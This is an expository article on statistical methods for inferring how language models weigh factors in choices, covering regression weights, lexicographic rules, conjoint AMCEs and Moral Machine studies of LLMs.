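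According to the repository, sex also can't be recovered from the status variable, the sample deliberately oversamples bad loans, and the widely used older version has severe coding errors. Weller and Barkett cite the older version. If their profiles carried its mistaken labels, the models were judging misdescribed borrowers, which would lower both accuracy and cosines. Weller and Barkett also told Grok that it approved too few borrowers compared with a historical rate of 70%, which is a product of the sampling, and Grok then called 99.5% of the borrowers good risks.

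### Correlated, omitted and miscoded factors

In records of past decisions, factors tend to vary together. For example, suppose a model scores flats as −2.0 × price + 0.8 × size, and each step up in price on the list comes with one step up in size. The score then equals −1.2 × price, and any two weights that add up to −1.2 fit the decisions equally well. Ridge regression with a small penalty gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is −0.6 and −0.6. The estimated weight on size is therefore negative, although the model's actual weight is +0.8.

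Factors are rarely perfectly correlated, but when two have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each one's weight is about three times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that different measures of importance often disagree when factors are correlated, and recommends raw regression weights because they shouldn't change when the correlations do. That reasoning holds for an unpenalised linear regression that has the right form and includes everything the judge uses. Experiments can avoid correlated factors by varying each one at random, but researchers can't vary the factors in real court cases and loans.

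Leaving out a factor biases the weights of any factors correlated with it. If size rises by 0.8 steps for each step in price and the researcher doesn't code size, a linear regression on the scores gives price a weight of

−2.0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = −1.36

Price seems less important to the model's decisions than it is, because the more expensive flats also have something that makes the model favor them. A court considers far more information than 45 yes-or-no answers, so the weights estimated from its decisions probably also reflect many such factors.

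Coding the cases also requires judgment, and researchers increasingly leave it to another language model. In a study by Chandak and colleagues, a language model drafted the codes and physicians reviewed them. Eight physicians later coded the cases again without seeing the original codes, and matched them 70% of the time. When the researchers refitted the regressions with the new codes and the same decisions, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for two.

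Weller and Barkett used GPT-5.4-mini to code the court cases, and the same model came closest to the court. A model might benefit from coding that reflects its own reading of the cases, but Grok came almost as close, so this is unlikely to explain the high cosines. More generally, a coded factor may not be what the judge responds to. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people who said they valued a quality in AI answers, such as factuality, gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as having it, but not to answers that scored higher on text measures designed to capture it.

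### When the model always gives the same answer

Suppose a model has seen 20 pairs of flats that differ by one step in price and has chosen the cheaper flat every time. A price weight of −2 gives each choice a probability of 0.88 and all 20 choices together a probability of 0.08. A weight of −5 raises the probability of all 20 to 0.87, and −10 raises it to 0.999. A more negative weight always fits better, so there is no best estimate.

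Statisticians call it *separation* when some weighted sum of the factors separates the two outcomes. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* states that finite estimates of the weights exist if and only if there is no separation. When they don't exist, software may still print a number because it stops searching at some point. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* reports that this number can vary considerably between programs.

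This problem is common with language models because their choices are often so consistent. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) had five models choose between software tools that did the same job. In one task, some tools took their inputs as separate fields and others as a single bundle. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus chose a tool with separate fields in every trial, so the regression had no finite estimate for either model. GPT-5.4 mini almost always did the same, and its estimated weight was 16.23, with a confidence interval that included zero. Considering only statistically significant weights would therefore miss one of the strongest preferences in the study.

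A penalty makes the estimate finite but partly determines its size. For the 20 pairs of flats, ridge regression gives a price weight of −2.1 when λ is 1 and −3.9 when λ is 0.1. Ratios of weights, which solved the problem of noise, don't help here. Weights of −9, 3 and −1 reproduce every choice of the lexicographic rule for flats, but so do −90, 3 and −1. Price could therefore count three times as much as size or thirty times as much, and the estimated ratio depends on the penalty.

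Conversely, if a model always gives the same answer when a case is repeated and the estimates are still finite, no weighted sum of the coded factors reproduces all its choices. Fitted probabilities between 0 and 1 then reflect the formula's errors, not variation in the model's answers. Something close to this probably happened in the medical study. Eleven of the twelve models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases, yet a method designed to correct for separation barely changed the estimates.

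Asking a consistent model the same question again adds little information. Chandak and colleagues tested whether each decision-maker weighed the four values unequally and found significant differences for 10 of 12 models but only 11 of 25 physicians. They counted ten replies per case for each model and one for each physician. Ten identical replies multiply the test statistic by ten, so the two proportions aren't comparable. Researchers can learn more by adding cases or, where the model answers directly, by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens. A model that makes the same choice every time a case is repeated may still give that choice log-odds of 4 in one case and 9 in another, and a researcher can run a linear regression on those numbers.

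### What the cosine compares

The lens model's G compares the predictions of two weighted sums, whereas the cosine compares their weights. The two measures are equal for linear rules with standardised, uncorrelated factors, but can differ widely otherwise. If one lender looks only at the length of a loan, another looks only at its amount, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.9, the cosine between the lenders' true weights is 0 but the correlation between their scores is 0.9.

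Standardising the factors, as Weller and Barkett did, also makes the cosine depend on how common each factor is. A yes-or-no factor that adds 2 to the log-odds has a standardised weight of 1.0 if it is present in half the cases, but 0.2 if it is present in one case in a hundred. A rare defect could therefore have little effect on the cosine even if it determines whether a trial is fair whenever it occurs.

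If either decision-maker is not additive, its weights are only the best linear summary of its decisions on a particular set of cases. Take two factors, A and B, coded −1 when absent and 1 when present. One judge scores cases as A + B and another as A + B + 3AB. When all four combinations are equally common, a linear regression gives both judges a weight of 1 on each factor, so the cosine similarity between their weights is 1. But when both factors are absent, the first judge's score is −2 and the second's is +1, so they decide the case differently.

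Now suppose B is present in only a tenth of the cases. The second judge's weight on A becomes 1 + 3 × (−0.8) = −1.4, because A usually appears without B, and without B it counts against the case. Neither judge has changed, but the cosine between their standardised weights drops to −0.59.

Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their weights leave out interactions and uncoded factors, and that a high cosine is only a proxy for similar decision processes. But they also call the estimated weights the "behavioral ground truth" about a model, which would be true only if the model were close to additive in the coded factors. A cosine can't test for additivity, but researchers can test for it by comparing how well the weighted sum and a formula that allows interactions predict the model's decisions on new cases.

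## Why good prediction does not show how a decision was made

A weighted sum may match most of a model's decisions, including ones not used to fit it. How much we can learn from this about the model's rule depends on how well a weighted sum would match decisions made with a different rule. For simple rules, we can calculate that exactly.

### Four rules and their best-fitting sums

In the examples below, the factors are independent, every level is equally likely, and the decision-maker never makes an error. The weights come from an ordinary linear regression with one weight per factor.

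Suppose first that a decision-maker scores options by multiplying two factors, X and Z, which each have levels 1, 2 and 3. If x and z are the deviations from the average level of 2, then

XZ = (2 + x)(2 + z) = 4 + 2x + 2z + xz

The last three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add. Both x and z have a variance of 2/3, so the main effects 2x and 2z contribute 4 × 2/3 each, or 48/9 together. The term xz contributes 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. A weighted sum captures everything except xz, so its R-squared is 48/52, or 0.92. The table gives the true scores, with the fitted ones in brackets.

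| | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 1 (0) | 2 (2) | 3 (4) |
| X = 2 | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 6 (6) |
| X = 3 | 3 (4) | 6 (6) | 9 (8) |

The sum is exactly right in five cells and off by one in each corner, but it gets the effect of X badly wrong when Z is 1 or 3. Raising X from 1 to 3 actually adds 2 points when Z is 1 and 6 points when Z is 3, while the sum always adds 4.

If the levels are instead −1, 0 and 1, their average is 0, so the main effects vanish and only the interaction xz remains, still with a variance of 4/9. The best weights are both zero, and so is R-squared. If each factor has an average level of μ and a variance of σ², the weighted sum's R-squared is 2μ² / (2μ² + σ²). With levels of 11, 12 and 13, it would be 0.998. The decision-maker multiplies the factors in every case, but R-squared changes with how far the average level is from zero compared with the spread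 of the levels.

The third rule is to accept only if two yes-or-no factors are both present. Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income (A) and a guarantor (B), each coded 1 if present and 0 if not. Writing each factor as ½ plus a deviation, a or b, gives

AB = ¼ + ½a + ½b + ab

The two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 1/16. The weighted sum captures only the main effects, so its R-squared is 2/3, or 0.67. The fitted sum is −¼ + ½A + ½B, which equals ¾ for applicants with both factors, ¼ for those with one and −¼ for those with neither. Predicting approval when the sum exceeds ½ gets every decision right, so the same formula has an R-squared of 0.67 and an accuracy of 100%.

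A more lenient model might approve applicants who have *either* an income or a guarantor. The regression again gives weights of ½ and ½ and an R-squared of 0.67, and only the constant changes, from −¼ to ¼. So the weights alone don't show whether a model requires both factors or accepts either. The weight of ½ also doesn't match the effect of a factor on any individual applicant. Under the strict rule, a steady income changes the decision from rejection to approval for someone with a guarantor and has no effect for someone without one.

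The last rule is lexicographic, with three yes-or-no factors. As with the flats, a weighted sum reproduces its choices exactly. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 work because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it, so lower-ranked factors can never outweigh a higher-ranked one.

Even equal weights predict most of the lexicographic rule's choices. Three yes-or-no factors make eight options and 28 pairs of options. Equal weights give the same choice as the lexicographic rule in 21 pairs, a tie in 6, and the opposite choice in one, where one option is better on the first factor and the other is better on the remaining two. If coin tosses settle the ties, equal weights predict 86% of the lexicographic choices. The agreement is high because in 19 of the 28 pairs, one option is at least as good as the other on every factor, so any sensible rule would choose it.

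### The robustness of linear models

In 1961, the psychologists Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson published an experiment with a rule that consisted entirely of interactions. People estimated the value of ellipses that varied in size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k), and learned the true value after each trial. The true value was

ij + jk + ik

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that adding up the three factors gave a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. As with the first product, the main effects account for most of the variance. If each factor runs from 1 to 7, for instance, they account for 94% of it, and the square root of 0.94 is 0.97. The people's own estimates had an average correlation of only 0.84.

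Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had reanalysed this experiment and four other sets of predictions in 1974. At the time, several researchers, including Dawes, believed that a weighted sum fitted to an expert's predictions worked well because it captured the expert's policy without the inconsistency. To test this, Dawes and Corrigan put the factors on a common scale and decided in advance whether each should count for or against. They then replaced the fitted weights with weights of random size, drawn 10,000 times for each task. The figures below are average correlations with the true outcome.

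| Task | Judges | Sum fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights predicted about as well as weights fitted to the judges, and equal weights predicted better in every task. The fitted sums may still have captured something about the judges' policies, but their success at prediction was not evidence that they had.

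Dawes explains the result by what decision analysts call a *flat maximum*, meaning that weights some way from the best ones produce nearly the same output. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, although the first gives more weight to Y and the second to X. Under the same assumptions, a sum of three factors with weights of 4, 2 and 1 has a correlation of 0.88 with an equally weighted sum. Positive correlations between the factors raise these figures.

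These studies predicted outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies to predicting a language model's decisions. A good fit is decent evidence that researchers have found factors related to the decisions and the direction of each relationship. It is much weaker evidence for the sizes of the weights, and weaker still that the model adds the weighted factors together. According to Dawes, linear models work well when a higher level of each factor goes with a higher outcome, whatever the levels of the other factors. An outcome that is the product of the factors meets this condition if their levels run from 1 to 3, but not if they run from −1 to 1.

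### Correlation as a test of a rule

In the early 1970s, psychologists tried to identify people's decision rules by comparing how well different formulas correlated with their judgments. In one study, a multiplicative formula correlated better than a weighted sum for 32 of 37 people who rated jobs. In another, the weighted sum correlated better for all 29 clinicians. *The Devil Rides Again* (Birnbaum, 1973) showed that the wrong formula can correlate better than the right one even when the data contain no errors.

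His first set of invented ratings followed the rule

rating = 30 + (X − 6)(4 − Z)

with X running from 1 to 8 and Z from 1 to 3. A higher Z raises the rating when X is below 6 and lowers it when X is above 6. A weighted sum nevertheless had a correlation of 0.930 with the ratings, while the standard multiplicative formula managed only 0.899, because it assumed that both factors and the rating had their zero points at 0. The second set was perfectly additive, but each doubling of a factor added one point. This time the multiplicative formula won, by 0.998 to 0.933, because the weighted sum required straight lines.

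Birnbaum recommended plotting the ratings against one factor, with a separate curve for each level of the other. If the rule is additive, the curves are parallel, whatever their shape. The additive data produced parallel curves, and the multiplicative data produced straight lines that crossed.

Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, made the same comparison with five sets of real judgments. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips. Under an additive rule, replacing the lightest left-hand chip with the darkest should change the judgment by the same amount whatever the right-hand chip is, but the change varied by a factor of more than two. An additive model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.983 with the judgments. Across the five experiments, the correlations ranged from 0.964 to 0.9997, yet every experiment showed statistically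 significant deviations from additivity. Anderson mentions that he and James Shanteau had found similarly high correlations even where the effect of one factor reversed.

Anderson explains that any plausible formula predicts low responses to low levels and high responses to high levels, which is enough to guarantee a high correlation. A test of a rule has to measure where the formula and the data disagree. In the experiment with the correlation of 0.9997, people chose a rod halfway in length between two others. The interaction between the two lengths accounted for only 0.07% of the systematic variation, but no rescaling of the responses could remove it. Anderson took this as strong evidence that people weren't simply averaging the lengths.

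Anderson did not think every significant deviation was reason to reject a rule. In an experiment on how heavy objects feel, a single outlying point made the interaction significant. He attributed it to people reaching the end of the rating scale and kept the additive rule. He was more worried about weak experiments, since failing to find an interaction looks like success to someone who favours an additive rule.

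When the responses are choices, the lines should show log-odds rather than probabilities. Even parallel lines would not answer Hoffman's objection that a different process could produce the same responses.

### When an as-if rule is enough

Someone who only wants to predict which flats a model will shortlist may reasonably not care how it decides. A weighted sum is short, easy to check and often accurate, and Dawes argued for using such sums in real decisions, such as graduate admissions. In the lexicographic example, weights of 4, 2 and 1 predict every choice correctly if the options only ever have three yes-or-no factors.

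The reply is much less convincing when the user wants to advise someone or change a decision. Under the strict lending rule, telling an applicant with neither an income nor a guarantor that each is worth half an approval would be misleading, because getting only one changes nothing. Average accuracy also does not show where the errors fall. In the product example, they are all at the corners, where both factors are at an extreme, and the user may care most about those cases. An as-if rule is enough for forecasting similar cases, but a user who wants to explain or influence a particular decision needs evidence that the rule holds for that decision.

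### Tests that separate rules

The most direct test is to present pairs of options for which the candidate rules predict different choices. The table compares three rules for choosing between flats, with two levels for each factor. The first compares price, then size, then noise. The second gives a low price 4 points, a large size 3 and quiet 2. The third, known as *tallying*, gives each advantage one point.

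| Flat 1 | Flat 2 | Price first | 4, 3 and 2 points | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, small, noisy | Expensive, large, quiet | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheap, small, quiet | Expensive, large, quiet | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Cheap, large, noisy | Expensive, large, noisy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two pairs are enough to tell the three rules apart. The third does not help, and most pairs in a random sample would be like it.

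*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the search for informative pairs. It uses language models to propose rules, design pairs on which two rules disagree, collect choices and revise the weaker rule. To test the system, the researchers simulated choices from one of three rules (lexicographic, tallying or weighted-additive) and started it with the other two. After five rounds without noise, the better of its two final rules predicted the proportion of choices with a mean squared error of 0.0025, compared with 0.066 for the starting rules. This was not statistically significantly different from the true rule's error of 0.0006. However, a language model rated how closely the mechanisms of the recovered rules resembled the true ones at an average of only 0.70 on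 a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise in the choices lowered both the accuracy and the resemblance.

The same system then ran experiments on 250 people and found a formula that covers all three rules. It weights each factor by its reliability raised to some power. A power of 0 gives equal weights, a power of 1 gives ordinary weights, and a large power lets the most reliable factor dominate. With reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a power of 4 is just enough to make the first factor outweigh the other two combined, so the choices become lexicographic. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) also distinguishes the three strategies by how unevenly the weight is spread across the factors. These methods can show how much one factor dominates a decision, but not whether the decision-maker weighed the other factors or stopped before considering them.

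Finer levels help to separate these possibilities, because a better flat can outweigh a small enough saving in rent under a weighted sum, but never under a strict lexicographic rule that puts rent first. A decision-maker might also use a *lexicographic semiorder*, moving on to the next factor unless the difference on the current one exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold for rent is 50 euros and three flats have 40, 45 and 50 square metres for 600, 640 and 680 euros. The second flat beats the first on size, and the third beats the second on size, but the first beats the third on rent, which is a cycle that no additive rule can produce.

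When researchers don't have a specific rival rule to test, they can compare the weighted sum with a flexible model on held-out cases, as the hiring study did with its random forest. If the flexible model predicts much better, that suggests the sum is missing something, but it doesn't show what. A small gap is reassuring only for cases like those in the sample, and only if the flexible model had enough data to learn an interaction. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated choices from five rules, including a plain weighted sum and a lexicographic semiorder, and fitted four kinds of models to them. The more flexible models generally predicted better across all the rules. Since one of those rules was a weighted sum, a flexible model's better predictions aren't necessarily evidence against a weighted sum. Researchers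 can check this by simulating choices from the fitted sum and measuring how much better the flexible model predicts those.

Researchers also need to know the *noise ceiling*, which is the highest accuracy any formula could reach given how much a model's replies to the same case vary. Suppose a model gives the same reply every time in half the cases and splits 70–30 between two replies in the other half. The noise ceiling is then (1 + 0.7)/2, or 85%. A weighted sum with 80% accuracy is therefore 5 percentage points below the best possible result, although it is 20 points below perfect accuracy.

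Researchers can estimate the ceiling on prediction accuracy by sending each prompt many times and measuring how often the model gives its most common answer. With few repeats, the estimate will be too high. If a model chooses between two answers at random with equal probability, the more common answer will make up 75% of three replies on average, although nobody can predict new replies correctly more than half the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the expected answer from one set of replies and scoring it on another.

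Finally, researchers can test predictions outside the fitted range. Suppose the true score is the product of two factors, X and Z, and a weighted sum is fitted to levels 1 to 3 of each. The fitted sum is 2X + 2Z − 4. When both factors are 10, it predicts 36, but the true score is 100. A failure like this doesn't prove that the factors interact, because a straight-line fit can also fail when the factors' effects are additive but curved. Checking whether the effect of one factor on the score or log-odds stays the same when the other changes is more informative. A language model might also use a different rule when the levels are unusual, so a failure at the extremes doesn't show that the sum was wrong in the original range.

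### Which rules language models follow

Few studies have directly tested which of these rules a language model follows. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares models with three simulated players, including one that switches options only after failing to get a positive payoff. But in its tasks, models learn from repeated payoffs rather than weigh listed factors.

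Freedman and Toni's results are some evidence against pure tallying, which means counting the factors on which an option is better. Tallying was 17% less accurate than their fitted weights at predicting held-out choices. This result doesn't show whether the models weighed the factors or based each decision on only one.

Shopping experiments give more direct evidence of how models decide. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials in which 17 models chose products while the researchers varied ratings, prices and other features. A higher rating raised the probability of choosing a product by 30 to 80 percentage points for 14 of the models, and by 81 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Price had somewhat less effect when ratings differed, which the researchers interpret as a sign of "hierarchical decision rules".

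However, an additive logistic rule also predicts that price has a smaller effect when ratings differ, because a lower price raises the probability of choosing a product less once a better rating has made it the likely choice. Under a strict hierarchy, price would have no effect whenever ratings differ, so a somewhat smaller effect is weak evidence for such a hierarchy.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a single factor determining a choice. The researchers asked nine models, all since superseded, to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. These factors combine into eight patient profiles, which make 28 pairs. Each model chose between the patients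 in each pair 30 times, and the researchers compared its choices with those of 289 people.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' drinking habits and health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who drank less. People generally put age first but could favour an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences closely resemble a lexicographic ordering, while people's are more nuanced and sensitive to context.

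The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion as a description of choices. But with three two-level factors, a weighted sum with weights of 4, 2 and 1 would produce the same choices as a lexicographic rule. The experiment therefore can't show whether the DeepSeek models ignored drinking and health or gave them too little weight to affect the choice.

The design also contains only one pair that could separate a lexicographic rule from a more balanced weighted sum with the same order of importance. In 19 of the 28 pairs, one patient is at least as good on every factor. In six more, each patient is better on one factor, so the choice shows only which of those two factors matters more. In two others, one patient is better on the most important factor and one other factor, and so wins under either rule. In the last pair, one patient is better on the most important factor and the other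 patient is better on the remaining two. For someone who puts age first, this is a choice between a young heavy drinker with a history of cancer and an old, healthy light drinker. People could favour the older patient here, but a weighted sum with a weight of 4 on age and weights of 3 and 2 on the other factors would too. People's greater flexibility in this experiment could therefore come just from a smaller weight on age.

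The models' consistency allows a stricter test. In a separate experiment with 14 pairs and 60 runs, each model went against its usual choice in between 0.2% and 6.2% of its replies, compared with 17.3% for people. The correct rule for a model should therefore predict at least about 94% of its replies to such pairs, so a rule that predicts only 80% would be wrong. But each model could see its earlier answers in the conversation, which may have made its choices more uniform.

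A follow-up could keep the difference in drinking and health but reduce the age gap from 40 years to 20, 5 and 1. A strict lexicographic rule would always favour the younger patient. A weighted sum or a lexicographic semiorder would switch to the older patient once the gap was small enough. To distinguish between those two, the researchers could then make the younger patient's other health problems more serious. A weighted sum would now switch at a larger age gap, while a semiorder would switch at the same gap as before because its threshold is fixed.

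## What conjoint experiments on language models measure

Dickerson and colleagues could test every possible pair of kidney patients because three factors with two levels each describe only eight different patients. Most realistic options have far more combinations. In *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014) described presidential candidates by eight factors, which allowed 186,624 possible candidates, but their 311 respondents judged only 1,733 pairs. A conjoint experiment therefore draws the levels at random and estimates the average effect of each level, rather than its effect in each combination of the other factors.

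### From random pairs to an average effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know how price, size and noise, each with two levels, affect a model's choice of flat. A program draws the levels of two flats at random, writes a description of each and asks the model to pick one. It does this 1,000 times, starting a new conversation each time. The researcher then lists all 2,000 flats, recording each flat's levels and whether the model chose it.

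About 1,000 of the flats are cheap and 1,000 are expensive. Suppose the model chose 750 of the cheap ones and 250 of the expensive ones. Because the levels were random, the cheap flats were about as large and quiet as the expensive ones and faced the same mix of competitors. The difference of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50 therefore estimates how much a low price raises, on average, the probability that the model chooses a flat.

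Hainmueller and his co-authors named this quantity the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE). Let Y(t, r, o) be the probability that the model chooses a flat with level t on the factor of interest and levels r on its other factors, when the competing flat is o. The AMCE of level t₁ compared with level t₀ is

AMCE = Σ [Y(t₁, r, o) − Y(t₀, r, o)] × p(r, o)

The sum covers every combination of r and o, and p(r, o) is how often each combination occurs. The two terms in the bracket differ only in the price of one flat; everything else, including the competing flat, is the same. Researchers don't need to observe both terms for the same pair of flats. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) explains that randomisation makes the difference between the two observed shares an estimate of the AMCE.

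The simple difference doesn't work if the researcher has ruled out some combinations of attributes. In an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and his co-authors described immigrants as doctors or scientists only if they had at least two years of college, so a raw comparison of doctors with cleaners would also have reflected differences in education. Researchers can instead calculate the difference separately at each level of education that both occupations can have, then average the results.

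The method rests on three assumptions:

- A choice doesn't depend on the other pairs in the experiment. People may compare a candidate with earlier ones, but a new conversation for each pair prevents this with a language model.
- The order of the two options doesn't matter. Language models often violate this assumption, but if the program draws both options in the same way, the estimate is still a valid average over the two positions. A model that always picked the first flat would have an AMCE of zero for every factor.
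- The levels are random, and every combination in the average can occur. *MoCa* (2023), an early study of AMCEs in language models, used stories from published psychology experiments instead of random ones, and warns that this selection may have biased its estimates.

### What an AMCE shows about a decision rule

None of these assumptions is about how the decision-maker combines the factors. Hainmueller and colleagues point out that the AMCE is valid whether respondents add up weighted factors, decide lexicographically or take the first option that is good enough. The table gives the AMCEs for three rules from the previous section, with all eight flats equally common and ties settled by coin toss.

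| Rule | Low price | Large size | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price first, then size, then noise | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 4, 3 and 2 points | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Tallying | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

All nine numbers are correct average effects, but the first row is not a set of weights. Size has half the AMCE of price, yet under this rule no gain in size can make up for a higher price. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) likewise notes that its AMCEs put effects on a common scale but are not rates at which people would trade one factor for another.

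The AMCE of a low price compares how often a cheap flat is chosen with how often an otherwise identical expensive one is, each facing the same competitor. In the first row, a low price raises the chance of being chosen from 0 to 0.5 on average against a cheap competitor, and from 0.5 to 1 against an expensive one, so the AMCE is 0.50. This differs from the probability that a cheap flat beats an expensive one, which is 1 under the lexicographic rule.

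An AMCE also depends on how the other factors vary. If every flat in the experiment cost the same, the AMCE of size under the lexicographic rule would rise from 0.25 to 0.50, although the rule hadn't changed.

When factors interact, even the sign can depend on the mix of options. Suppose a balcony raises the probability of choice by 0.40 for flats that overlook a park and lowers it by 0.10 for flats that overlook a busy road. If a quarter of the flats overlook the park, the AMCE is

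0.25 × 0.40 − 0.75 × 0.10 = +0.025

The average effect is positive, although a balcony counts against three flats in four. The AMCE would be +0.15 if half the flats had park views, zero if a fifth did, and −0.05 if a tenth did. With a zero AMCE, a researcher might conclude that the model ignores balconies, even though they affect every choice. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) reports that researchers tend to draw this conclusion from narrow confidence intervals that include zero.

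Hainmueller and colleagues see the dependence on p(r, o) as both a strength and a risk, because researchers can weight the combinations as they occur in the real world but can also pick weights that exaggerate an effect. They advise weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to, and always reporting the weighting. If a model will choose from real listings, matching the mix of flats in those listings seems a good enough reason to use unequal weights.

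### Does a positive AMCE mean that most people approve?

Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a feature can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. A positive AMCE therefore doesn't show that most voters like the feature, although political scientists often read it that way.

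Suppose three people choose between flats that may have furniture, a balcony and a lift. The first wants furniture and decides on that before anything else, so furniture raises a flat's chance with this person by 0.50. The other two prefer unfurnished flats, but consult furniture only if the flats tie on balcony and lift, so it lowers the chance with each of them by 0.125. The AMCE is the average of the three effects:

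(0.50 − 0.125 − 0.125) / 3 = +0.083

Two of the three people would rather have the flat without furniture, but the one who cares most outweighs them.

Defenders of the AMCE accept the mathematics but reply that an average ought to reflect how strongly people feel. In an election, the AMCE is the average change in a candidate's share of the vote, which is what most studies of voting are meant to explain. In the defenders' example, nearly all right-handed voters might pick a right-handed candidate over a left-handed one who was otherwise identical. Counting how many voters prefer each feature would then make handedness one of the most important factors in politics, but its AMCE would be close to zero because real candidates differ in ways that matter more. The defenders also argue that a typical survey collects too few answers per person to count how many people prefer a feature. However, Abramson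 and colleagues provide a way to put bounds on that proportion.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The AMCE is the right quantity for forecasting vote shares, but not for claiming that "most voters prefer" something.

The problem of misjudging a majority doesn't arise with a single language model. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) separates averaging over combinations of levels, which gives one effect per decision-maker, from then averaging over decision-makers. A study of one model with one prompt involves only the first step, but that step can cause a reversal by itself, as in the balcony example. The handedness argument also applies here, since a model might prefer a feature in every otherwise equal pair and still have a tiny AMCE for it.

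Researchers can query the same model many thousands of times, which largely removes the practical obstacle. With eight two-level factors, the seven other than the balcony have only 128 combinations, so 128 pairs that differ only in the balcony would show how often a balcony helps. Anyone who claims that a model "prefers" balconies should report the number of pairs in which the balcony helped alongside the AMCE.

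An experiment on one model also has only one respondent. Hainmueller and colleagues group answers by respondent when they calculate the uncertainty of an AMCE, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. Asking one model more questions reduces the uncertainty about that model but not about other models. If a researcher pools several models, or one model playing several characters, the objection about majorities again applies in full.

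### The Moral Machine

The best-known conjoint experiment on language models, the Moral Machine experiment, was first run on people through a website. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the visitor chooses which of two groups it kills. Visitors from 233 countries made 40 million of these decisions. The scenarios vary nine factors. Six describe the groups: species (people or pets), number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three are whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve.

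In scenarios about species, the choice is always between a group of people and a group of pets. The AMCE is therefore the share of decisions that spare the people minus the share that spare the pets, and it can reach 1. The AMCE of about 0.6 for human participants means that they spared the people roughly 80% of the time.

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, put written versions of the scenarios to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as humans do, but GPT-4's preferences were stronger. A follow-up by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, covered 52 models. Versions of GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for both species and number, so they spared people over pets more than 95% of the time. Updates could reverse a preference.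 Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an AMCE of 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly.

PaLM 2 had an AMCE of −0.3 for number, which looks like a preference for saving fewer people. But when Takemoto asked it to justify such choices, it often falsely replied that fewer people would die. The model may have misread who would be killed, and we can't tell from an AMCE whether a model misread the scenario or preferred the outcome.

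Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger models are closer to humans. The study covered 75 configurations of models with between 0.27 billion and about 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Most answered 10,000 scenarios, and those that reasoned before answering got 5,000. Each model's nine AMCEs, a₁ to a₉, form a vector, and the study measured its distance from the human vector, h₁ to h₉:

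D = √((a₁ − h₁)² + … + (a₉ − h₉)²)

The distance from humans scaled as model size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to humans, so halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale. Reasoning models were closer to humans than other models of the same size, especially among small models. The sizes of the proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, and nearly all the models date from 2024 and 2025.

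A single distance does not show which factors differ or in which direction. The human AMCE for sparing pedestrians rather than passengers is about 0.1. Models with AMCEs of 0.4 and −0.2 are equally far from it, but only the second reverses the human preference.

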